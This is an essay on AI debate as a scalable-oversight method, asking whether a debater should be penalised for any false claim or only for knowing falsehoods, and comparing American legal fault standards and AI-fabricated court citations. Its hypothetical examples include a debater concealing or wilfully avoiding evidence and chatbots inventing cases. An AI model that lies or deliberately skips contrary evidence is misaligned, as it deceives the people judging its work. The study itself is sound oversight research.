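# Strict liability or knowing falsehood: when should an AI debater be penalised for a false claim?

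## AI debate and the choice of a penalty rule

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two AI debaters argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them (a human or a weaker AI model) picks the winner. Whoever runs the debate has to decide how to treat a debater that makes a false claim. One rule penalises every claim that proves false, while another penalises a false claim only if the debater believed it was false. Courts have long faced the same choice, for example when lawyers mislead them, and they also use standards between the two.

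### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems when their outputs contain flaws too subtle for a human to find. Training needs someone to reward good outputs, and a second AI system could help by pointing out the flaws. But its criticism might also be wrong, so someone has to criticise that in turn, and repeating this step leads to a debate.

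AI debate is a zero-sum game in which two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as to pick whichever debater said the most useful true thing.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. At each step the judge might think the question settled, but the next statement supplies a fact the judge lacked. The debate ends when neither side expects another statement to change the judge's mind. It can be short because it follows only one of the huge number of possible lines of argument. If the debaters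 are strong, that one line is evidence about the rest, because each side could attack wherever the other was weakest.

Debate can settle a question that is too large for the judge to check alone. Suppose debater A states how many primes there are among the first 2ⁿ whole numbers, which are too many for the judge to test. A must also state the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and debater B says which. A splits that half again, and after n rounds the two disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues used this kind of argument to prove that a debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory. The judge needs only a polynomial amount of time. A judge who checks one proposed answer, with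 no opponent to help, can settle only problems in the class NP, which PSPACE contains. Irving and colleagues offer the result as an analogy, because human judges are not algorithms. The prime-counting game applies strict liability, because A loses if the count is wrong, whether A lied or made a mistake.

With human judges and ordinary language, debate depends on the paper's central claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. Where the claim holds, they hope that debaters trained against each other will end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can, because a lie gives the opponent an easy win. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, compared the debaters to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. The comparison is imperfect because an advocate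 in court has a side to defend, whereas these debaters choose their answers and may choose the same one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still counts debate among the primary approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

### A false claim about a drug trial

Suppose a regulator must decide whether a drug is safe enough to approve. The trial report is 300 pages long, and the official acting as judge has an hour. Debater A argues for approval and says that no treated patient had liver failure. Debater B finds one case recorded in an appendix and shows the judge the page.

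The original proposal allows this last step. When a source is too large for the judge to read, the debaters may reveal small parts of it, provided nobody can fake them. The judge can therefore be sure that A's claim is false, but the page from the appendix doesn't show how A came to make it.

### Where a penalty can enter

The most direct way to penalise a false claim is through the verdict. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes the original rule as one under which judges automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie, and drops the rule for its own debates. The later sections of *AI safety via debate* explain why the rule was so severe. A debater need only expose a flaw in any one of its opponent's arguments; otherwise the judge would have to follow every branch and the debate would no longer be short. The paper also suggests telling judges to punish misleading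 conduct once the other side has exposed it, even if the outcome then leaves the original question unanswered. The drawback is that the drug may be safe enough to approve despite one liver failure, and in that case an automatic loss for A means that the side with the wrong answer wins. A milder rule lets the judge weigh the falsehood with everything else. For instance, the prompt for debaters in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) mentions "deductions for unsupported claims or misrepresented evidence".

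A penalty can also come directly out of the training reward, the number that training pushes a model to increase, without going through the verdict. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a current set-up at Google DeepMind. A model acting as judge votes eight times. The debater that proposed a solution receives the share of votes in its favour, r, and its critic receives 1 − r, so six votes for the solution give 0.75 and 0.25. The judge votes on whether the final answer is correct, whatever the quality of the reasoning, so a false remark lowers a debater's reward only if it loses votes. Separate deductions apply to form. A critique that runs over its word limit loses reward in proportion to the excess, and a badly formatted response gets −1 instead of its reward.

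Kenton and colleagues deduct nothing for falsehood, but a deduction for falsehood could sit in the same place. A's reward would become

r − λF,

where λ is the size of the penalty and F is 1 if A's claim breaks the rule and 0 if it does not. With r = 0.75 and λ = 0.5, A wins the debate and takes home 0.25, no more than B. The verdict on the drug stays as it was. Everything in dispute between the two penalty rules concerns when F should equal 1.

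Finally, a false claim can be penalised once a system is in use. Under the plan in Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, debate continues after release. Another AI can still challenge the system's answers, and developers periodically retrain the system with the same rewards as before, so a false claim to a real user still feeds back into training. An operator could also exclude the claim so that nobody relies on it, or people could bear the penalty. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, consider sanctions for the developer who built a careless system or the person who instructed it to mislead. They see no case for any sanction where the falsehood came from bad information supplied by someone else.

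### Whether the claim is false, and what the debater knew

In everyday use, being "caught in a lie" means both that the claim was false and that the speaker knew it was false. B's page from the appendix settles only whether the claim was false.

Writers define "lie" differently. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the hearer to believe, whether or not it is actually false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study of lie detection in language models, require that the statement be false and that the speaker disbelieve it, but do not require an intention to deceive. Evans and colleagues leave out belief and call an AI system's statement a lie if it is false and strongly selected to benefit the speaker with little regard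 for truth. "Knowing falsehood" is a safer term for a false claim that the debater believes to be false.

Evans and colleagues also define terms that separate the two questions. A system is *truthful* if everything it states is true, *honest* if it believes everything it states, and *undeluded* if everything it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must therefore be truthful, so a false statement shows that the system is dishonest, deluded or both. Strict liability covers both failures because it penalises every claim that proves false, whereas the knowing-falsehood rule covers only dishonesty.

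Crossing true and false with believed and disbelieved gives four combinations:

| | The debater believes the claim | The debater disbelieves the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | Neither rule penalises it | Neither rule penalises it |
| **The claim is false** | Only strict liability penalises it | Both rules penalise it |

A speaker can make a true claim while believing it to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a prisoner under interrogation makes up a claim that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade turns out to be there. On the traditional definition, the prisoner lied. A rule that enforced honesty for its own sake would penalise a debater that did the same, but strict liability and the knowing-falsehood rule would not, because both require a false claim. These two rules differ only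 when a debater believes its false claim, so the disagreement between them is about whether to penalise sincere mistakes.

The argument for treating sincere mistakes like lies is that they do the same damage. If B had missed the appendix, the official would have approved the drug on a false premise whatever A believed. Against this, Evans and colleagues think it unfair to penalise a system for a statement that all the information available to it supported. Knowing falsehoods also give more reason to distrust the debater. Cooney and colleagues observe that a single harmful act can be hard to tell from a mistake that is unlikely to recur, while evidence that the model also held a bad goal is a stronger sign of more harm to come. If A missed the appendix, the regulator has reason to distrust that claim and perhaps A's searches in general, but if A concealed it, the regulator has reason to distrust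 everything A has said.

Real models are less clear-cut than the table suggests. "Belief" here means whatever internal state best explains why a model acts as if a claim were true or false, and researchers dispute what that amounts to. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model that developers have trained to say the sky is green. It may have come to believe this, or it may produce the words as a reflex, with no internal sense of asserting anything false. Strict liability would penalise the reflex even though it is not a knowing falsehood. Neither rule covers a debater that misleads using only accurate statements, through how it selects and frames them. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines that problem.

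### The ladder of fault

The law recognises degrees of fault between strict liability and knowing wrongdoing. The *Model Penal Code*, a model criminal statute from the American Law Institute, grades them by a person's state of mind about the relevant facts. For a debater, the relevant fact is that its claim is false.

Strict liability (the Code's term is "absolute liability") applies regardless of the speaker's state of mind or care. A negligent speaker was unaware of a serious risk that the claim was false but should have been aware of it. A reckless speaker was aware of that risk and made the claim anyway. A knowing speaker was aware that the claim was false. The Code ranks purpose above knowledge, but *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a US Supreme Court decision on threatening messages, notes that the law does not often distinguish the two, and the difference matters little here. Greater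 fault always satisfies a lower standard, so a rule against negligent claims also covers reckless and knowing ones.

As the Supreme Court explains, negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have realised, whatever the speaker actually thought, whereas recklessness and knowledge both require a finding about the speaker's own mind. For AI systems, Evans and colleagues define a negligent falsehood as a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Their test is based on the information the system had, what AI of the day can understand, and the standards of the field. They deliberately exclude the system's reasons for making the statement.

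The liver-failure claim can land on any rung, depending on what debater A did before making it.

| What debater A did | Degree of fault | Standards that penalise the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Read the appendix, including the entry | Knowledge | All four |
| Saw the appendix listed and did not open it | Usually recklessness | Strict liability, negligence, recklessness |
| Skimmed the appendix carelessly | Negligence | Strict liability, negligence |
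| Searched properly and missed the entry | None | Strict liability |

The unopened appendix is harder to judge, because much depends on its title. If the contents page lists "Serious adverse events", A presumably saw that the appendix might contradict its claim and was reckless to make the claim anyway. If the title is "Addresses of trial sites", ignoring it was hardly even careless. If it is "Liver failure: case narrative", A's fault starts to look like knowledge. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless that person actually believes it does not exist. The Supreme Court has a narrower doctrine of wilful blindness, which Rantanen (2011) set out on the patent-law blog Patently-O. It requires that the person believe the fact is highly probable and also take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A debater that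 told its search tool to skip the appendix might meet that test, but one that merely never opened it probably would not.

A debater that skims is likewise negligent if it never considers that it may have missed something, and reckless if it realises that it read too quickly to justify saying "no" but says it anyway. Either debater could have said "I found no liver failure in the pages I read", which would have been true in every row except the top one. *AI safety via debate* allows such claims by letting debaters state how confident they are, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it.

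In every version, the judge sees the same false sentence and the same page from the appendix. A record of which files A opened would distinguish some of the versions, but it would not show how A understood the text. Should A be penalised in every row of the table, only in the top row, or down to some row in between? And can anyone tell the rows apart reliably enough to apply the chosen rule?

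## Fault standards for false statements by lawyers

American federal judges often hear false statements from lawyers who know the case better than they do. They have three main powers to sanction (penalise) a lawyer for this: Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a statute known as section 1927, and an unwritten "inherent" power. Lawyers also owe courts a professional duty of candour, which disciplinary bodies enforce. These standards require different degrees of fault, and none imposes strict liability. A lawyer who checked properly, said something false in good faith and corrected it on learning the truth would not be penalised under any of them.

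The answers also differ by region. District courts try cases, and twelve regional courts of appeals, known as circuits, hear most appeals. Each circuit can interpret the same rule differently until the Supreme Court settles the question.

### Rule 11: certifying a reasonable inquiry

Rule 11 applies to the papers that lawyers file in civil cases, but not to discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence. Anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its factual claims "have evidentiary support", its legal arguments are not frivolous, and its purpose is not harassment or delay. A judge can sanction the lawyer, law firm or client responsible for a breach.

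The certificate concerns whether a claim was supported and checked, so a lawyer can comply with it while saying something false, and can breach it with a guess that happens to be right. Suppose a lawyer tells a court that no patient in the drug trial had liver failure, but the appendix to the trial report records a case. The lawyer has not broken the rule if they searched the report properly and missed the case, but probably has if they only skimmed it.

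Courts could once sanction lawyers under Rule 11 only for bad faith. They applied this subjective test from 1938 and rarely sanctioned anyone in the rule's first forty years (Rodriguez, 2026, *Harboring No Hallucinations*). Bad faith was hard to prove, as the Third Circuit's *Wharton v. Superintendent Graterford SCI* (2024) explains, so judges were reluctant to act and the rule deterred little. A 1983 amendment replaced the subjective test with a duty of reasonable inquiry and required judges to sanction every breach. Critics complained that lawyers had become afraid to argue new legal theories. A 1993 amendment kept the duty but made sanctions optional and gave lawyers time to withdraw a bad filing.

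The leading case on the objective test began with a publisher's mistake. Business Guides printed trade directories and planted small errors in them, called seeds, to catch competitors who copied. In 1986 it asked a court for an emergency order against Chromatic, a one-man company, claiming that ten of its seeds had turned up in Chromatic's directory. The judge's law clerk spent an hour telephoning the businesses listed and found that nine of the ten entries contained no error. A Business Guides employee had compiled the list by comparing its printed directory with questionnaires the businesses had filled in, and she assumed the directory was wrong wherever the two differed. But some of the differences existed because her colleagues had corrected mistakes in the questionnaires.

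In *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991), five of the Supreme Court's nine justices held that clients who sign court papers must make a reasonable inquiry, just as lawyers must. They rejected Business Guides' argument that the court should sanction a client only for bad faith, and noted that the client is often better placed than its lawyer to check the facts. The magistrate judge had accepted the company's account of how its errors arose, but the trial court still dismissed the suit permanently and ordered the company to pay Chromatic's expenses of $13,865.66.

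How much checking is reasonable depends on the circumstances. The magistrate judge excused Business Guides' law firm for the first filing, because the matter seemed urgent and the client was experienced. But he faulted the firm for pressing on without examining the other seven seeds after a few minutes of checking had shown that three of the ten were invalid.

A lawyer's claim of ignorance can itself prove the breach. In *Wharton*, prosecutors in Philadelphia conceded that a court should vacate a murderer's death sentence and said that they had "carefully reviewed the facts". They did not mention his attempt to escape while leaving a courtroom, which was on his criminal record. Two supervisors testified that nobody on the committee reviewing the case had known about the escape attempt. The Third Circuit agreed with the trial judge that, if this was true, the office had no reasonable basis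 for claiming a careful review. It equated the objective test with negligence and quoted the drafting committee's refusal to allow an "empty-head pure-heart justification".

Intent can still affect whether a judge imposes a sanction and how severe it is. In *Wharton* the sanctions were mild. The district attorney had to apologise in writing to four members of the victims' family, and his office had to give a full and balanced account of the facts in similar cases before the same judge.

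Under Rule 11, an opponent who wants sanctions must first send the motion to the lawyer and wait 21 days. If the lawyer withdraws or corrects the disputed court filing in that time, the opponent cannot file the motion. So when an opponent brings the complaint, lawyers can be sanctioned only if they stand by a bad claim after a warning. The sanction must be no harsher than deterrence requires. Rodriguez lists reprimands, compulsory training, fines paid to the court, striking out the filing and referral to disciplinary authorities. A judge can make the lawyer pay the opponent's legal fees only if the opponent asked for sanctions and the payment is needed for effective deterrence.

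### When the judge acts unprompted

Judges can also start the process on their own initiative, by ordering the lawyer to explain why a filing should not be sanctioned. The 21-day period does not apply in that case. The committee that drafted the 1993 amendment wrote that judges would ordinarily issue such orders only in situations "akin to a contempt of court". Circuits have disagreed ever since about whether that remark raises the degree of fault required for a sanction.

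The Second Circuit's *In re Pennie & Edmonds LLP* (2003) arose from a trademark dispute over pasta sauce. Before the law firm Pennie & Edmonds took over the defence, its clients had given the court a label and an invoice that supposedly dated from 1993. The label carried a bar code that did not exist until at least 1998, and the invoice had a telephone area code introduced after 1993. One of the clients, Frank Brija, offered an innocent explanation. The firm questioned him, found further reasons for doubt and questioned him again. He insisted he was telling the truth, and the firm filed his sworn statement. Without any request from the other side, the trial judge later decided that no lawyer could objectively have believed the statement. He accepted that the firm had acted in good faith but sanctioned it by ordering it to send his opinion to all its lawyers.

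The Second Circuit cancelled the sanction by two votes to one. It reasoned that an objective standard is fair when the lawyer has 21 days to reconsider, but here the judge had acted long after the firm could have withdrawn the statement. The majority thought lawyers who feared such a sanction would hold back evidence they honestly thought plausible. It preferred to let such evidence in and have the other side test it, even if a jury would occasionally give it too much weight. It therefore required subjective bad faith, as the court already did for contempt. It left open what standard applies when a judge acts early enough for the lawyer to withdraw the filing.

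Judge Underhill, who dissented, thought the text ruled this out. One part of Rule 11 sets an objective standard for what counts as a breach, and another part governs procedure. He saw no basis for letting the procedure change the definition of a breach. He also objected that the majority had based its standard mainly on its own view of policy and one sentence in the committee's notes.

Most circuits have stayed with the objective test. Rodriguez, who writes mainly about court filings with AI-invented citations, places the First, Third, Fifth, Sixth and Tenth Circuits in that group. The Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh require conduct akin to contempt, and only the Second expressly requires subjective bad faith. The Third Circuit recognises that courts should take extra care with a lawyer who did not have the 21 days to retract, but it would take that care when deciding on sanctions, without changing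 the fault standard. The Philadelphia prosecutors had enough time to retract in the month and a half between the judge's order and the hearing, but chose not to.

The Second Circuit offered no evidence of how much honest material lawyers would withhold under the objective test. Still, its decision to tie the standard of fault to the chance to retract is persuasive, because a speaker who repeats a claim after a specific challenge has less excuse for not checking it. A debate could use the same approach, penalising carelessness only when a debater stands by a claim its opponent has challenged, and requiring proof of dishonesty otherwise.

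### Section 1927: prolonging a case

Section 1927 of Title 28 of the United States Code lets a judge make a lawyer who "multiplies the proceedings in any case unreasonably and vexatiously" pay the resulting costs, expenses and legal fees, but no more. A false statement therefore falls under the statute only if it prolongs the case. The statute does not cover clients, and the circuits disagree about whether it covers law firms. *Affirming Firm Sanctions* (2017) counted five that allow sanctions against a firm and three that allow them only against individuals. A lawyer facing sanctions has a right to a hearing.

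The circuits also disagree about fault, and the disagreement is harder to follow because they use "bad faith" in different senses. The term ordinarily means dishonesty, but some courts recognise an objective kind, which they judge from what the lawyer did. Those courts can say they require bad faith without requiring proof that the lawyer was dishonest.

The Eleventh Circuit's *Amlong & Amlong, P.A. v. Denny's, Inc.* (2006) takes this approach. The Amlong firm represented a restaurant worker who said that her manager had repeatedly raped her. When questioned, she lied about her immigration status, and none of the ten Denny's employees who gave evidence supported her account. But she passed two polygraph tests that her lawyers had arranged. The firm then filed a 63-page list of corrections, with 868 changes to her testimony. A magistrate judge heard the lawyers testify and found that they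 had believed her and had made the corrections out of concern for accuracy. The district judge read the transcript, concluded that the corrections were meant to cover up weaknesses in the case, and ordered the lawyers to pay more than $400,000.

The Eleventh Circuit reversed the order because the district judge had rejected findings about the witnesses' credibility without hearing the witnesses. It also explained that the standard of fault requires at least recklessness, so negligence is not enough. The court measures recklessness by how far the conduct departs from that of a reasonable lawyer, whereas the *Model Penal Code* treats people as reckless only if they are aware of the risk. The Eleventh Circuit still treats state of mind as useful evidence, because an act done with a bad purpose is more likely to be unreasonable. That evidence can be hard to interpret, and in this case two judges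 drew opposite conclusions about the same lawyers' motives.

In 2021 the Sixth Circuit said that sanctioning a lawyer requires "more than negligence but less than bad faith". The usual authority for this standard is its decision in *Red Carpet Studios Div. of Source Advantage, Ltd. v. Sater* (2006). The lower boundary is unclear, because the court also allows sanctions against a lawyer who "reasonably should know" that a claim is frivolous, which sounds like ordinary negligence. The State Bar of Michigan's summary of *Bojicic v. DeWine* (July 2025), in which the court upheld sanctions under both section 1927 and Rule 11, lists much the same test among the issues.

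According to the Wisconsin Law Journal's *Objective bad faith suffices for sanctions* (2006), the Seventh Circuit requires subjective bad faith for sanctions only if the lawyer's conduct had "an objectively colorable basis", meaning a plausible justification. Otherwise, reckless indifference is enough. The Ninth Circuit (2017) calls its test subjective and requires either bad faith or recklessness combined with something more, such as frivolousness or an improper purpose.

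The Fourth Circuit requires bad faith but, as a district court noted in *Viper Publishing, LLC v. Bailey* (2021), has not decided whether objective bad faith is enough. The Third Circuit required bad faith or intentional misconduct in *In re Prudential* (2002). The Eighth Circuit accepted reckless disregard of a lawyer's duties in *Tenkku v. Normandy Bank* (2003), and the D.C. Circuit did not decide between recklessness and bad faith in *LaPrade v. Kidder Peabody* (1998). The lawyers in *Amlong* asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter, but it declined, according to SCOTUSblog's *Amlong & Amlong, P.A. v. Denny's, Inc.* (2012). Some of the circuits' positions rest on decisions that are decades old.

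| Fault required under section 1927 | Circuits, with the year of the decision |
|---|---|
| More than negligence, less than bad faith | Sixth (2021) |
| Recklessness, judged from conduct | First (1990), Fifth (1988), Eighth (2003), Tenth (1987), Eleventh (2006) |
| Reckless indifference, or subjective bad faith if the position was plausible | Seventh (2006) |
| Recklessness plus frivolousness or an improper purpose, or else bad faith | Ninth (2017) |
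| Bad faith, of a kind not yet settled | Fourth (as of 2021) |
| Bad faith, which a judge may infer if the conduct was completely without merit | Second (1986) |
| Bad faith or intentional misconduct | Third (2002) |
| Undecided between recklessness and bad faith | D.C. (1998) |

A lawyer who carelessly skimmed the drug-trial report would probably avoid sanctions in every circuit except perhaps the Sixth. A lawyer who left an appendix titled "Serious adverse events" unopened and kept litigating for a year based on the false claim would risk sanctions in most circuits, though the Third Circuit would still require proof of bad faith or intentional misconduct.

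### Inherent power

Federal courts can also punish misconduct without relying on any rule or statute, because they could not do their work if people were free to defy or deceive them. This inherent power covers clients as well as lawyers, and conduct outside the courtroom as well as in it.

In *Roadway Express v. Piper* (1980), lawyers had ignored deadlines and court orders in an employment-discrimination suit, and the trial judge ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees. Section 1927 did not yet cover such fees. The Supreme Court held that a judge could award them under the inherent power, but only after a specific finding such as bad faith, which the trial judge had not made. The Court required this finding mainly because judges claim inherent power for themselves, whereas Congress can rewrite a statute and a public process produces the federal rules. It observed that inherent powers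 are "shielded from direct democratic controls" and called for restraint. In addition, each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, and bad faith is one of the few exceptions.

*Chambers v. NASCO* (1991) shows how far judges' power to punish misconduct extends beyond the written rules. Russell Chambers agreed to sell a television station to NASCO, changed his mind and transferred the station's property to a trust to keep it out of the court's reach. His side then filed false and frivolous papers and used delaying tactics. The trial judge made him pay NASCO's entire legal bill of almost $1 million, and the Supreme Court upheld the order by five votes to four. Rule 11 could have dealt with the false papers but not with the rest of the scheme. The Court told judges to rely on the written rules when those are adequate.

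In *Sofaly v. Portfolio Recovery Associates, LLC* (2025), the Third Circuit upheld sanctions under both Rule 11 and the trial court's inherent power. A debt collector that reports a debt to a credit bureau must say if the debtor disputes it, and the debtor can sue if it does not. Two lawyers had their staff handwrite rambling letters in their clients' names, with one vague sentence disputing the debt buried among irrelevant remarks. They hoped that the debt collector's software would miss the sentence so that they could sue and collect fees. Their court papers claimed that the clients had sent the letters personally. The trial judge dismissed the cases under Rule 11. She awarded fees under her inherent power because she believed Rule 11 did not allow them. The lawyers had explained the plan at a hearing, which gave the Third Circuit evidence of intent that courts seldom get.

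Without such evidence, proof of bad faith often fails. In *In re Earl Carroll* (2019), the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of Michigan rejected one lawyer's request to sanction another. Neither side had offered evidence, and the judge refused to infer a bad motive from the filings. Even when bad faith is clear, a fee award under the court's inherent power can cover only fees that the innocent side would not have paid without the misconduct.

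### The duty of candour

Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of fact or law to a court or offering evidence they know to be false. Lawyers must also correct their own earlier false statements of material fact or law to the court. State disciplinary authorities enforce this duty of candour with penalties that range from a reprimand to disbarment.

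"Knowingly" means with actual knowledge, but the Model Rules allow a disciplinary body to infer that knowledge from the circumstances. Under the official commentary, a lawyer "cannot ignore an obvious falsehood". If a lawyer copied figures from the appendix page that recorded the liver failure and then denied that there was any such case, a tribunal could infer knowledge without a confession. Such inferences make a subjective standard workable even though nobody can observe a belief directly.

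Inferring whether someone lied can also go wrong. At the first two hearings in *Business Guides*, the company and its lawyers told the magistrate judge that their nine false charges were a coincidence, and he doubted their good faith. They gave the explanation about the questionnaires only at a third hearing, and he accepted it. If he had needed to decide earlier whether they were lying, he might well have got it wrong, but the objective test allowed him to sanction them without deciding that.

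Courts sometimes also enforce candour through Rule 11, which requires less proof of fault. In *Wharton* the Third Circuit endorsed the view that the rule implies a duty of candour, which lawyers breach if they should have known after reasonable investigation that a claim was false. The court added that candour rules out half-truths and statements that are literally true but misleading. It expected more candour when nobody argues the other side. The prosecutors and the prisoner both wanted the death sentence vacated, so neither had a reason to mention his escape attempt. AI debate has the same weakness if both debaters choose the same answer.

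### Securities law: a real case of near-strict liability

American securities law imposes something close to strict liability for a false statement, alongside standards that require more fault. Suppose the company developing the drug wants to sell new shares to the public. It must first file a registration statement describing its business and risks, and the company's statement includes the sentence "No treated patient had liver failure."

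Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, an investor can sue the company that issued their shares if its registration statement contained a false statement that would matter to a reasonable investor. The investor does not have to show that anyone lied or was careless. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court called the issuing company's liability "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". But the company owes nothing to an investor who knew the truth when buying, and it can reduce the damages by proving that something else made the share price fall.

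Directors, the banks that underwrite the sale and some others can be liable for the same sentence, but they have a due-diligence defence. They must prove that they investigated reasonably, had reasonable grounds to believe the sentence and did believe it. This is a negligence standard with the burden of proof on the defendant. For parts of the document that rest on an expert's authority, such as audited accounts, directors who are not the expert need only show that they did not believe the passage was false and had no reasonable ground to believe it was.

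Investors can sue for fraud under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the related Rule 10b-5 over false statements made almost anywhere, including in a press release. They must prove scienter, which the Supreme Court described in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) as "intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". The courts of appeals also accept some forms of recklessness, although the Supreme Court has never decided whether recklessness is enough.

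Each standard therefore gives a different result for the same sentence. If the company's scientists searched the trial data properly and missed the case of liver failure, the company is still liable. A director who made a reasonable investigation is not liable, and nobody has committed fraud. The strictest standard applies to the company, which controls the facts, receives the investors' money and can check the formal document before filing it.

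Even here, belief matters when the speaker gives an opinion. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. Courts would thus treat "We believe the drug is safe" differently from the flat statement about liver failure.

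The table puts all these standards together, starting with the one that requires the least fault.

| Standard | Who can be liable | For what | Fault | Procedure | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities Act, section 11: company | Company issuing the shares | Material falsehood or misleading omission in a registration statement | None | Investor's lawsuit | Damages |
| Securities Act, section 11: others | Directors, underwriters, certain experts | The same | Negligence, with the burden on the defendant to prove care | Investor's lawsuit | Damages |
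| Rule 11, on an opponent's motion | Lawyers, firms, clients | Filing without factual or legal support, or for an improper purpose | Objective unreasonableness | 21 days to withdraw, then a motion | What deterrence requires, sometimes including fees |
| Rule 11, on the judge's initiative | The same | The same | Objective unreasonableness in most circuits, conduct akin to contempt in some, subjective bad faith in the Second | Order to explain, with no guaranteed chance to withdraw | What deterrence requires, but not the opponent's fees |
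| Section 1927 | Lawyers, and firms in some circuits | Prolonging a case | From "more than negligence" to bad faith, depending on the circuit | Notice and a hearing | Extra costs and fees that the conduct caused |
| Securities fraud, Rule 10b-5 | Anyone who makes the statement | Material falsehood connected with buying or selling securities | Intent, or recklessness in the courts of appeals | Lawsuit by an investor or the government | Damages, civil penalties |
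| Inherent power | Lawyers, clients and others | Abuse of the court's process | Usually subjective bad faith | Notice and a chance to respond | Fees, dismissal and other orders |
| Duty of candour, Model Rule 3.3 | Lawyers | False statement or evidence put before a court | Actual knowledge, which a tribunal may infer | Disciplinary proceedings | Reprimand, suspension or disbarment |

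## One kind of falsehood under each standard: fabricated citations

Since 2023, American judges have received many filings citing cases that AI chatbots invented. These filings are useful for comparing the two standards because the false claim is much the same each time, and anyone with a legal database can check it in minutes, but what the lawyer knew varies widely. Some lawyers had no idea that a colleague had used a chatbot. Others kept defending a citation after their opponent had said the case didn't exist.

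A lawyer who pastes in a citation without looking it up usually assumes that the case is real. Most of these falsehoods are therefore careless or reckless when the lawyer files them, and a rule against knowing falsehoods would excuse them even though they can do damage. Rodriguez describes a California case, *Lacey v. State Farm*, in which retired judge Michael Wilner was persuaded by authorities cited in a brief, then tried to read them and found that they did not exist. In a Georgia divorce case, the trial court issued an order drafted by the husband's lawyer that relied on nonexistent cases.

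### Two cases under a bad-faith standard

The first well-known case began when Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyers answered with a filing that cited nine cases ChatGPT had invented. When the judge asked for copies, they supplied excerpts from the supposed opinions, which included the names of real federal judges.

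In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), Judge Castel considered Rule 11 sanctions on his own initiative. In the Second Circuit, sanctions that a judge initiates require subjective bad faith, and he found it in both the lawyer who did the research and the lawyer who signed the filing. The researcher had not realised that ChatGPT could invent cases, but he later saw strong signs that some were fake and avoided finding out. The signer had falsely claimed to be on holiday to get more time. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge falsely named as the author of an opinion.

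Nine months later, in *United States v. Cohen* (2024), another judge of the same court applied the same standard and imposed no sanction. Michael Cohen, once Donald Trump's lawyer, had filed a motion to end his post-prison supervision early. It cited three cases invented by Google's chatbot Bard, which Cohen had taken for a search engine. He had passed the citations to his lawyer, who assumed they came from another lawyer on Cohen's side with a strong reputation and filed them without checking. The judge believed this account and, Rodriguez reports, found at most "extreme carelessness, not intentional bad faith".

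None of these lawyers looked up the cases before filing, so they were about equally careless at that point. Mata's lawyers were sanctioned because of what they did after others questioned the citations. *Cohen* shows the drawback of a bad-faith standard, since the lawyer was not penalised for a falsehood that a few minutes' work would have caught.

An objective standard gives a different result on similar facts. In *Daniel Gentry v. Calvin Thompson et al.*, Judge Barbier (2026), also acting on his own initiative, dealt with a brief from the New Orleans city attorney's office that cited nine invented cases. Jalen Harris, a junior lawyer, had started his research on Westlaw, then turned to ChatGPT and checked nothing it gave him. His supervisor revised other parts of the brief but did not ask about the fake cases, although they stood out as a list of bullet points. Under the Fifth Circuit's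 objective test, the judge did not need to decide whether either man had been dishonest. He fined Harris $250 and the supervisor, who had not used ChatGPT, $1,000, because the supervisor had about thirty years' experience and a duty to check his staff's work.

England's High Court similarly distinguished knowledge from carelessness in its *Ayinde* judgment (June 2025), which dealt with two cases. In one, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research, which included 18 non-existent cases. The court did not pursue him for contempt, because he had not known the material was false, but it referred him to his regulator.

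### Conduct "tantamount to bad faith"

Judges can also fail to distinguish clearly between bad faith and carelessness. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (July 2025), three lawyers from a national firm were defending Alabama in a suit over its prisons. One partner, against firm policy, added citations from ChatGPT to two routine motions without checking them. The colleague who had drafted the motions signed and filed them without checking the additions. The head of their practice group had skimmed one motion. Neither he nor the signer knew that the partner had used ChatGPT. After opposing counsel noticed problems with the citations, all three lawyers admitted the errors.

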